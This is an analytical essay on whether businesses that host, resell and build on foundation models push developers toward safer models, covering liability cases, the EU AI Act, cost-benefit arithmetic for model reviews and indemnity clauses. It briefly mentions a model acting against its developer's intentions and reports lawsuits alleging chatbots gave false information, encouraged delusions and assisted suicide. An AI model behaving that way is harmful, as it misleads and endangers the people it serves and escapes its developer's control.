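# Do the businesses that host, resell and build on AI models make the developers of those models safer?

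## Who stands between a model's developer and its users?

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other businesses adapt or build products on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train some of the best-known ones and sell access to them directly. But many people use these models through a business that did not train them, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website, a software company that has added a writing assistant, or their employer. That business can lose customers or face a lawsuit when the model misbehaves, so it has a reason to want a safer one. It is less clear whether such businesses demand safer models from the developers, or whether those demands change the models.

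A developer is a company that trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses another company's model in its own work or product. A platform hosts, lists or distributes other companies' models or AI apps, as cloud marketplaces and app stores do. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, makes the GPT models and also runs the GPT Store (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*).

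### One request to a chatbot

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the chat window on the shop's website and asks about a late parcel. The shop bought its chatbot, Fin, from Intercom, a software company founded in Ireland. (The company has since taken the product's name, and Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy it, according to The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026). It still uses the name Intercom in its customer documents.)

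The customer sees little more than a chat window. The shop can read the conversation, and it decides which help pages Fin draws on, how Fin should behave and which procedures Fin may carry out. Sher, in *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for the lawyers and security staff of Intercom's customers, makes the shop responsible for testing all of this before launch. But the shop doesn't choose the model, and it can't remove personal details from a message before the message goes to an AI company, because Intercom offers no such feature.

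Intercom picks the model, comparing candidates on measures such as how many queries they resolve, how often they make things up and how fast they answer. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026), which covers the outside companies that may process customers' personal data, names Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as AI processors. Intercom advertises that Fin switches automatically between several developers' models and Intercom's own, so the shop may well not know whose model wrote a given reply. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts 15 to 20 components that Intercom has built around the models. These check the question, retrieve passages from the shop's help pages, rank them and validate the draft reply. If confidence is too low, Fin passes the conversation to a person.

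When Fin uses Claude, Anthropic's model, the request may go through Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts other companies' models. AWS runs each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot access. AWS told customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that developers receive neither their prompts nor the models' outputs. But AWS automatically scans the traffic for abuse.

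Anthropic, at the far end of the chain, is the only company in it that can retrain Claude for everyone. Until mid-2026 it saw none of the conversations that passed through Bedrock. Now a business that wants to use either of two new models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, must let Anthropic keep its prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, objected that regulated companies had used Bedrock instead of buying from developers directly because of the old guarantee. Intercom promises its customers that AI providers store nothing persistently, so it could not run these two models through Bedrock without breaking or changing that promise.

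Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream business often has limited access to a model and only partial knowledge of how it was made, while the developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with the model. The downstream business can also weaken the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on a smaller dataset), even when the dataset is harmless and nobody intends the effect.

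Developers already police the businesses and users further down this chain to some extent. They publish and enforce usage policies, which set out what customers and their users may not do with a model. Intercom passes some of the developers' terms on to the shop, and AWS may check Bedrock traffic for breaches of a developer's policy as well as its own. Sher describes the developers' checks somewhat inconsistently, saying in one passage that automated classifiers examine the prompts themselves and in another that developers review only data about the prompts. Both kinds of check are aimed at misuse downstream, and a usage policy gives the shop no way to correct a fault in Claude.

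### Three kinds of safety

A shop and a developer can both ask for "safety" but want different things. Data security means protecting the customer's information from leaks, theft and unauthorised use, including use for training. If a stranger obtains the shopper's address from the chat records, data security has failed.

Output safety means that a model in ordinary use avoids harmful, false, unlawful or abusive behaviour. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is unsafe in this sense even if no records leak.

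Severe risk is the risk of large-scale harm to the public, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or a model acting against its developer's intentions. Williams and colleagues mention criminals who use a model to find flaws in software, and terrorists who use one to acquire and deploy biological weapons. Neither group is likely to do this through a service that handles parcel enquiries.

Intercom's published terms with its AI suppliers mostly concern data security. Intercom bars these suppliers from training on customers' data, requires them to delete it, and stays liable to the shop if a supplier causes a breach of the data-processing agreement. For the quality of the answers, Sher refers customers to the product's stated limits on accuracy and to their own testing.

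Data security can conflict with the other two kinds of safety. A developer that keeps no conversations cannot go back and read the one in which its model gave dangerous advice, and it has less evidence when it looks for patterns of misuse. The retention rule for Fable 5 lets Anthropic review past conversations but takes a protection away from the customer. A business that demands "safety" from its supplier may therefore be asking for more of one kind and less of another.

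### Gatekeepers, willing and conscripted

Lawyers have a name for a private party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service or approval: a gatekeeper. The standard account is a 1986 article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who had in mind the lawyers and accountants without whom a corporate fraud cannot go ahead. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for making gatekeeping a legal duty. In plainer words:

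1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
2. Private parties have too little incentive of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, such as friction in the gatekeeper's other business relationships.

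The fit is loose because a model can be unsafe without any misconduct, but the conditions still help sort the chain. Private incentives are strongest for data security, because a leak hurts the shop and Intercom directly, and weakest for severe risk, because most victims would not be party to any of the contracts involved. Detection gets harder in the same order. A shop can spot wrong answers by reading a sample of transcripts, but it lacks the staff and access to find out whether Claude would help a skilled attacker break into a power company.

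Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets businesses use and modify OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. A developer with that many buyers can lose one with little effect. A large cloud provider that refuses to host a model comes closer to controlling access to it, though the developer can still sell directly.

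Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away anyone who fails a simple test, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A marketplace that checks a model once, before listing it, is a bouncer. Intercom worked with Anthropic to develop Fin and tests models continually, so it could act as a chaperone.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists three well-known weaknesses of gatekeepers: they may care more about escaping liability than preventing harm, they depend for their income on the clients they watch, and their oversight has gaps when several of them work on one transaction. Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same deal to share information, since they may not suspect anything until they pool what they know. The chatbot chain has the same problem, because the shop holds the transcripts, AWS holds the traffic, and Anthropic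 knows how it trained the model.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) uses the term enforcer-firm for a large business that government requires to police the companies it deals with. Unlike an auditor, who may lose a client by refusing to sign, an enforcer-firm is usually the paying client of the companies it polices, and its main sanction is to take its business away.

One example comes from US banking. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brought its first enforcement action, against the credit card issuer Capital One. Sales staff at an outside call centre had strayed from the bank's script and told some cardholders that add-on products were free. Customers had paid about $140 million for these products over two years. The bureau faulted the bank's oversight, not its script, and imposed a $25 million penalty. It required Capital One to audit contractors on site and to have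 the right to end their contracts if they did not comply. It also barred the bank from recovering the penalty from anyone else.

Citibank went beyond a script by reviewing recordings of its telemarketers' calls. The telemarketing firm knew which calls the reviewers would hear and used a misleading script only on the others. In 2015 the bureau ordered Citibank to reform its oversight and pay a $35 million penalty. Van Loo concludes that an oversight system has to produce results, not just exist.

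Firms often police each other without being ordered to. Van Loo describes banks that inspect land pledged as collateral in case the borrower is contaminating it, and insurers that monitor the businesses they insure. Legal responsibility can also motivate policing. A drug company that is held responsible for its ingredient supplier's violations has a reason to audit the supplier, even though no rule requires an audit. Most deployers of AI are in one of these two positions, with some legal exposure of their own but no standing order to police a developer. Banks are a partial exception because their supervisors expect them to oversee outside suppliers.

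The difference matters because a firm that is protecting itself can stop once it is protected. If a developer promises to cover the firm's legal costs, or a filter catches the embarrassing replies, the firm has largely solved its own problem, but the model may be no safer. The bureau ruled out the first kind of protection for Capital One when it stopped the company from passing its penalty on.

Van Loo's model only partly applies to AI. Most deployers are far smaller than the developer, whereas Citibank was far bigger than its telemarketers. The large cloud companies are likelier to fill Citibank's role. When a supplier is also very large, government can pursue it directly, as US authorities did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when they pursued the rig's owner, Transocean, along with BP. There is also little evidence that enforcer-firms work. Kristin Hickman, who reviewed Van Loo's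 article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted how little anyone knows about when such firms are effective, and repeated Van Loo's own worries about shirking and box-ticking.

### What a downstream business can do

A business without a regulator behind it still has five levers.

| Lever | In the chatbot example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a model | Intercom declines to build a model into Fin | Fin's users; others too, if the developer fixes the model to win the sale |
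| Attach conditions | Intercom's contract forbids training on customers' data | The customers it covers, unless the developer offers everyone the same term |
| Inspect | Intercom tests a model, or asks the developer for evidence | Fin's users; others too, if the developer acts on the findings |
| Add filters | Intercom or the shop blocks certain questions or replies | People who use the filtered product |
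| Leave | Intercom moves Fin to another developer's model | Fin's users; others too, if the developer learns why and responds |

Filters differ from the other measures because they require nothing from the developer. A filter is separate software that screens a model's inputs or outputs. AWS offers filters on Bedrock that each customer configures. If Claude sometimes misstated consumers' refund rights, Intercom could block every reply that a shop's help pages do not support, and the shop's customers would stop seeing the mistake. The filter would not change the trained parameters behind the mistake, so another company's chatbot that used the same model without the filter would still be exposed to it. Anthropic might never hear of the problem, particularly under a contract that stops it from keeping conversations, and Intercom would have less reason to report it. A deployer's filter does even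 less against severe risks, since anyone planning an attack can access the model another way.

A business can put more pressure on a developer by leaving, at least in principle. Intercom ran the first version of Fin on OpenAI's models, and Fortune (2024) reported that it moved to Claude for the second. In a customer story published by Anthropic, Intercom's staff describe testing models for accuracy, customer satisfaction, response quality and the share of queries resolved. Accuracy is part of output safety, so a developer that wants Intercom's business has a reason to improve it, but none of these criteria gives the developer a reason to reduce severe risk.

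Other departures have had nothing to do with safety. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

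Switching also takes work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Some 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year, so developers have good reason to believe that a customer might leave. But of those who reported a replacement, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. A customer who dislikes how a model behaves has to dislike it enough to do that engineering, and adding a filter will often take less work.

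## What does a business risk when it uses someone else's model?

Whether a business replaces a model, or even tests it, depends on how much a failure would cost. Courts have begun to establish part of that cost. The best-known cases concern an airline's chatbot, a maker of hiring software and Google, and so far only the airline has had to pay under a judgment.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

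Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and claimed within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

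In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had given a customer false information and the airline had not taken reasonable care to prevent this. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told people, chatbots included. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

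The case settles less about AI models than its fame suggests. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have run on a foundation model. The decision does not mention a supplier. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

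Still, the reasoning would also apply to the online shop that uses Fin. A customer who relies on a wrong answer can sue the shop without finding out who made the model. Because the test is reasonable care, a shop that has tested its chatbot has a defence that Air Canada lacked. This gives shops a reason to test, and to keep good records of the tests whether or not the answers improved.

### Hiring software as the employer's agent

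Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers. US laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it was neither, because it was a software vendor.

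In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order issued that July, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent when employers hand it a job that they traditionally do themselves, such as turning applicants down. At the hearing, she had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who bought it had no idea. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

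Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. In *Algorithm as Agent*, the legal researcher Chang develops this limit into a general test based on who holds the power to decide. Under that test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees their files, or if the software only recommends but recruiters almost never override it.

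The claims of intentional discrimination ended in 2024, but the claims of disparate impact survive. These concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday's tools had handled about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Chang describes these applications as processed. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes them all as rejected, which is less likely because employers hire some of the people they screen.

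In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law as well. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday had tried to make its own liability depend on its customers'. Lin refused, holding that under California law an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. On 6 July 2026 Lin refused Workday permission for an early appeal on the age claims, the latest step in the docket kept by Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and told reporters that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

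Lin's order also repeated the settled rule that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring. Sellers reports that employment lawyers advise employers to vet vendors, even those that advertise their tools as free of bias, because the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for a vendor's mistakes. The threat of federal enforcement has since weakened. Chang recounts that the commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, and that an executive order that April directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Rejected applicants can still sue, and in October 2025 California added automated decisions to its own definition of an agent.

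The theory probably doesn't cover the companies that train foundation models. No such developer is a defendant in Mobley's case. Chang argues that the publisher of an open-weight model is not the agent of an employer who downloads and runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. Chang treats *Walters v. OpenAI* as a case close to the same limit. In that defamation case, which OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025, a journalist chose the prompt, read ChatGPT's false answer and recognised it as false within about an hour and a half. A developer that rents a general model to a hiring-software company looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet than like Workday, since the employer has delegated its decision to the software company. If so, this kind of lawsuit will affect the developer only when a vendor like Workday passes the pressure on.

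The litigation may also make it harder for customers to check for bias. According to Law360, a federal judge ruled on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants cannot have it. Under US law, a company can generally lose that privilege by showing the material to outsiders. A vendor that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to test under its lawyers' direction and keep the results from the employers who need them.

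### Google and the Character.AI app

A lawsuit in Florida involved companies closer to the development of the model. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old child, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk with invented characters. Setzer died by suicide that year, moments after an exchange with one of the characters, according to the complaint.

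Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a product that began inside Google and left with its founders. Google later licensed the technology, hired key engineers back and sold Character AI cloud services. Garcia's lawyers argued that these ties made Google the manufacturer of a component part, like a company that supplies a part for someone else's car. Google answered that Garcia had not alleged that the app contained any proprietary Google part, or that Google had substantially participated in integrating one.

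In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claim proceed. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a note on the order by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the allegations that persuaded her were that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided technical infrastructure that the app could not do without. Conway also declined to rule out liability for aiding the app maker's alleged misconduct, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and Google disputed them. Its spokesperson said, in a statement quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

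That dispute will not go to a jury, because Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The terms are not public. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

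A deployer cannot rely much on one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations. An ordinary developer is also much less involved in its customers' products than Google allegedly was in this one. Anthropic sells the same Claude to thousands of businesses and does not help most of them design anything. Conway traced the harmful conversations to alleged defects in the app's design, and a developer in Anthropic's position could say that someone else designed the app. But a supplier that helps with the design, as Anthropic did with Fin, has more reason to worry.

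The lawsuits that put the most pressure on a developer don't involve a deployer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, the states can sue the model's developer directly, and the businesses that host, resell or build on its models will have played no part in any safety improvements that result.

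### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on users of AI before anything goes wrong. Its definition of "deployer" is narrower than usual and covers an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's model and sells it under its own name, that company is a "provider" and the employer that buys the tool is the deployer.

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include recruitment tools but not, for example, a chatbot that answers questions about parcels. An employer that uses a recruitment tool must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the tool. It must ensure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the tool. If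 it has reason to think that the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Employers therefore have time to prepare for Article 26, and no authority can yet fine anyone under it.

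When it does apply, it will require the employer to report a problem to the company that sold it the hiring tool, but not to the developer of the model inside. Nor does Article 26 oblige the employer to test that model or ask how its developer trained it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine the problem from the tool builder's side. Their hypothetical system uses an outside company's model to help read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The tool's builder must show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence. The Act requires developers to share some documentation, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that gaps may remain, and that the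 employer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully.

A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and a company can legally become the manufacturer of a chatbot by putting its own name on one that another firm built.

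The directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer if the manufacturer built the component in, or agreed to its inclusion, and the component made the product defective. Components can be intangible, so a foundation model inside a product appears to qualify. The injured person may claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer waive that contribution by contract if its software supplier is a small firm. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions, and developers will presumably use this defence often.

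The law covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone. In Europe, a parent in Garcia's position could use this law, but someone in Moffatt's or Mobley's position would have to use others.

The directive's strict liability changes why a business would check a model. A business can defend itself under a negligence rule by showing that it took care, but a thorough review that misses the defect is no defence under the directive. A review therefore helps only if it prevents harm or produces evidence that the fault lay in the model. Such evidence gives a product maker a better chance of recovering from the developer what it paid in compensation.

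### Lost customers and market value

A business may fear losing its customers more than losing a lawsuit, but there is little public evidence that customers leave when a supplier's model fails. Air Canada's known loss is the C$812.02 it was ordered to pay. Workday's case is undecided and concerns Workday's own software. The terms of Character.AI's settlement are secret, and a payment to bereaved families would not show how many users or business partners left.

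In other industries, businesses have lost much of their market value after accidents involving equipment they didn't own. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that BP lost $105 billion of market value, or 55%, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. BP did not own the rig, but it ran the drilling project and faced $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, so the fall in its share price reflected costs that investors expected. A shop whose chatbot gives wrong answers for a week faces no costs on that scale, and the public may never learn of the errors unless somebody sues.

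### When a check pays

How much checking would these risks justify? A business that thinks only of its own money should check a model when

(fall in the probability of harm) × (size of the loss) × (share the business bears) > cost of the check.

Suppose a company's chatbot could fail in a way that costs $5 million in claims, refunds and lost business. A specialist review of the model would lower the probability of that failure by one percentage point, from 3% to 2%. The company would bear 60% of the loss, and its insurer or the developer would cover the rest. The review would be worth 0.01 × $5 million × 0.6 = $30,000 to the company. If it costs $80,000, the company would not buy it.

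The review would cost far more than the company would gain from it. Even a company that bore the whole loss would gain only $50,000. With the other figures unchanged, the potential loss would have to reach about $13.3 million before the review paid for itself, so a large bank might order one where a retailer would not. Awards like Moffatt's are small by comparison, since Air Canada would have to lose about a hundred such cases to owe C$80,000. Mobley's case is more alarming for vendors because it combines so many small claims, and Sellers notes that the group could include hundreds of millions of applicants.

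Several customers could share the cost of the review, since they all use the same model and most of the work needs doing only once. If ten customers with the same exposure split the cost equally, each would pay $8,000 for a benefit worth $30,000.

The fall in probability is the hardest figure to estimate, because a review reduces risk only if it finds the fault and someone then fixes the model, refuses it or limits its use. Some reviews test for the wrong things. Sellers cites Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass a bias audit on its overall figures and still systematically screen out Black applicants. An employer that paid for such an audit would face much the same risk as before.

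The calculation changes again if our company can screen the chatbot's replies for $3,000 with a filter that removes nine-tenths of the risk that the review would have removed.

| Option | Cost | Expected saving to the company | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $80,000 | $30,000 | No |
| One-tenth share of a review | $8,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Filter | $3,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
| One-tenth share of a review, with the filter already running | $8,000 | $3,000 | No |

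The filter leaves the company $24,000 better off, compared with $22,000 for the shared review, and once the filter is running, even a tenth of a review costs more than it saves. The company therefore sensibly chooses the filter and tells the developer nothing. The shared review would be the better choice if the filter were expensive enough or missed enough failures. But filters are likely to work best against failures that a deployer can recognise in a single reply, such as an invented refund policy or an insult, and these also embarrass the deployer most.

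The other omission is harm to people outside the contract. If the same failure would also do $20 million of damage to strangers who could never recover it from the company, lowering its probability by one point is worth $250,000 in total, more than three times the cost of the review, but still only $30,000 to the company that has to decide. Liability law exists partly to close this gap, by letting injured people make the company pay for the harm. It works tolerably well for a passenger with a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but badly for severe risk. The victims of a cyberattack may never discover which model the attacker used or who supplied it, and a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, however large the damage.

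### Can markets reward safety anyway?

Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about private incentives. They argue that businesses already treat AI risk as a business risk, and that uncertainty about it is a major barrier to buying AI, so a developer that can reduce the uncertainty should win customers. They set out four ways to do this: insurance, audits, procurement standards and due diligence by investors. All four need information in a standard form, because buyers can't reward the safer of two models if they can't compare them. Once that information exists, they expect much of the enforcement to be financial, through insurance premiums, lost sales and the cost of capital.

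Their argument rests on a formula for what a risky investment is worth to a cautious investor:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely possible returns spread around that average, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. In another invented example, a company with a λ of 0.2 expects an AI project to earn $1 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The project is worth $1 million − 0.2 × $2 million = $600,000 to the company. If good evidence about the model's behaviour cut the standard deviation to $1 million, the project would be worth $800,000. On these numbers, the company should be willing to pay up to $200,000 for the evidence, which is more than the $80,000 the review costs.

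This is a fair correction to the calculation above, which counts only average losses and ignores how much managers dislike surprises. It may help explain why some companies check suppliers more thoroughly than their expected losses would justify. But the correction shrinks as λ falls, and Tomei and colleagues observe that λ is low during periods of hype, so buyers would care least about safety when they were most eager to buy. At a λ of 0.05, the same evidence is worth $50,000, and the company would again refuse the review.

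The formula also leaves out harm to strangers, because Tomei and colleagues state that E(X) stands for private returns and excludes effects on others unless someone deliberately includes them. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they want governments to standardise disclosure. That would make checking cheaper and more informative, which helps with the first half of the problem, but it would not give our invented company any reason to spend money on behalf of people who cannot make it pay for the harm.

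Their case studies also do not show a customer making an AI model safer. The closest example is Zoom, the video-call company, which faced criticism of its security during the pandemic. It hired outside firms to audit its systems and then introduced end-to-end encryption, an improvement that could benefit every user. One would want AI developers to respond to pressure in the same way, but Zoom's case concerned data security, where customers' interests are close to the public's. In another case, owners of commercial buildings responded to higher insurance premiums with improvements such as new roofs, but they had every reason to do so because they were protecting their own property.

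Tomei and colleagues also mention in passing that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain customer losses, to keep up their sales. A developer can make such a promise without retraining anything, but it then bears those losses itself. Since it is also the one company that could fix the model, it may decide that fixing it is cheaper than paying.

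## Who pays under the contracts when a model does harm?

Developers promise to cover only a narrow set of their customers' losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally agreed to pay if someone sues a business customer because a model copied a copyrighted work. Under their standard contracts, the customer pays if the model gave false information, helped an employer discriminate or contributed to a death.

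This result comes from indemnity clauses and from liability caps, which limit how much one party can recover from the other.

### From claim to payment

Suppose a retailer pays for Claude and uses it to write product descriptions. A publisher recognises sentences from one of its catalogues and sues the retailer for copyright infringement. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company's standard contract for businesses, the claim would go through four steps:

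1. The retailer promptly tells Anthropic about the lawsuit.
2. Anthropic checks that the indemnity applies. The claim must come from a third party, allege a violation of intellectual property, and concern the retailer's paid and authorised use of Claude. Claims about the data that Anthropic used to train the model count too.
3. Anthropic takes over the defence. It chooses the lawyers and the strategy and negotiates any settlement, while the retailer cooperates. The retailer can reasonably refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation.
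4. Anthropic pays the court's judgment or the settlement it has approved.

If the retailer reports the claim late or doesn't cooperate, and this materially harms the defence, Anthropic no longer has to pay.

Suppose the defence costs $400,000, the publisher wins $1 million, and the retailer had paid Anthropic $50,000 over the previous 12 months. Anthropic would owe the full $1.4 million, because its liability cap does not apply to indemnities.

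Now suppose that Claude made up a safety feature that a child's car seat does not have, and an injured family wins $1 million from the retailer. The indemnity does not apply because the claim does not involve intellectual property. The retailer could sue Anthropic, but the cap would limit its claim to 12 months' fees, or $50,000, even if Anthropic had been negligent. The retailer might well recover nothing, because Anthropic does not warrant that Claude's answers are accurate and makes customers responsible for evaluating them before use. The retailer would have to pay at least $950,000 of the damages, plus its own legal costs.

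### What the business contracts cover

OpenAI's business terms are similar. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover claims that a customer's use or distribution of a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. This protection applies to businesses that build on OpenAI's models and to those that buy ChatGPT Enterprise. In the May 2025 version of its main business contract, OpenAI did not cap its indemnity for these claims and promised not to reduce it materially without the customer's written agreement. It capped most other liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

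Microsoft and Google also indemnify paying customers, mainly against intellectual property claims. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, two partners at the law firm Goodwin wrote for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that customers must meet certain conditions to be covered, such as following the product's instructions exactly. They also found that developers negotiate individual deals only with their largest customers, although other businesses can buy a more expensive plan with a higher liability cap.

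OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the cover. They exclude claims over material that the customer had no right to put into the model, most trademark claims over output used in business, and claims over infringement that the customer knew or should have known about. Anthropic also excludes claims that someone infringed a patent by using an invention in Claude's output.

The exclusion for combinations is the greatest concern for businesses that build products on a model. Intercom, for example, combines the models in Fin with its own software for finding passages and checking replies. Anthropic refuses cover only to the extent that a claim arises from such a combination. OpenAI's terms for output are stricter and exclude any output that the customer modified or used with another company's products, whether or not this caused the infringement. A court might read the clause more favorably to the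 customer, but a software company can't count on that.

Anthropic's cover also extends only to its customer and the customer's staff, successors and assigns. The terms don't mention the customer's own customers. If Intercom bought Claude on these terms and a publisher sued an online shop over one of Fin's replies, the shop would need a separate promise from Intercom to be covered.

### Injury, discrimination and false statements

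None of the three best-known lawsuits over AI harm would have triggered these indemnities. Jake Moffatt complained that Air Canada's chatbot gave him false information about fares, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination in hiring, and Megan Garcia sued over her child's death. A company in Air Canada's position would have had to pay Moffatt itself even if its chatbot had run on Claude or GPT. Moffatt's claim was small, but the company would also have had to pay a $10 million claim itself.

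The customer may also have to cover the developer's losses. OpenAI's May 2025 contract required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their own applications. Suppose a start-up had built a companion app on GPT under that contract, and a bereaved parent had sued both companies. As the clause was worded, the start-up would have had to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages OpenAI had to pay. The clause made no exception for faults in the model itself.

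Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims related to the material that they or their users put into Claude and claims over use that breaks Anthropic's rules. They do not have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law.

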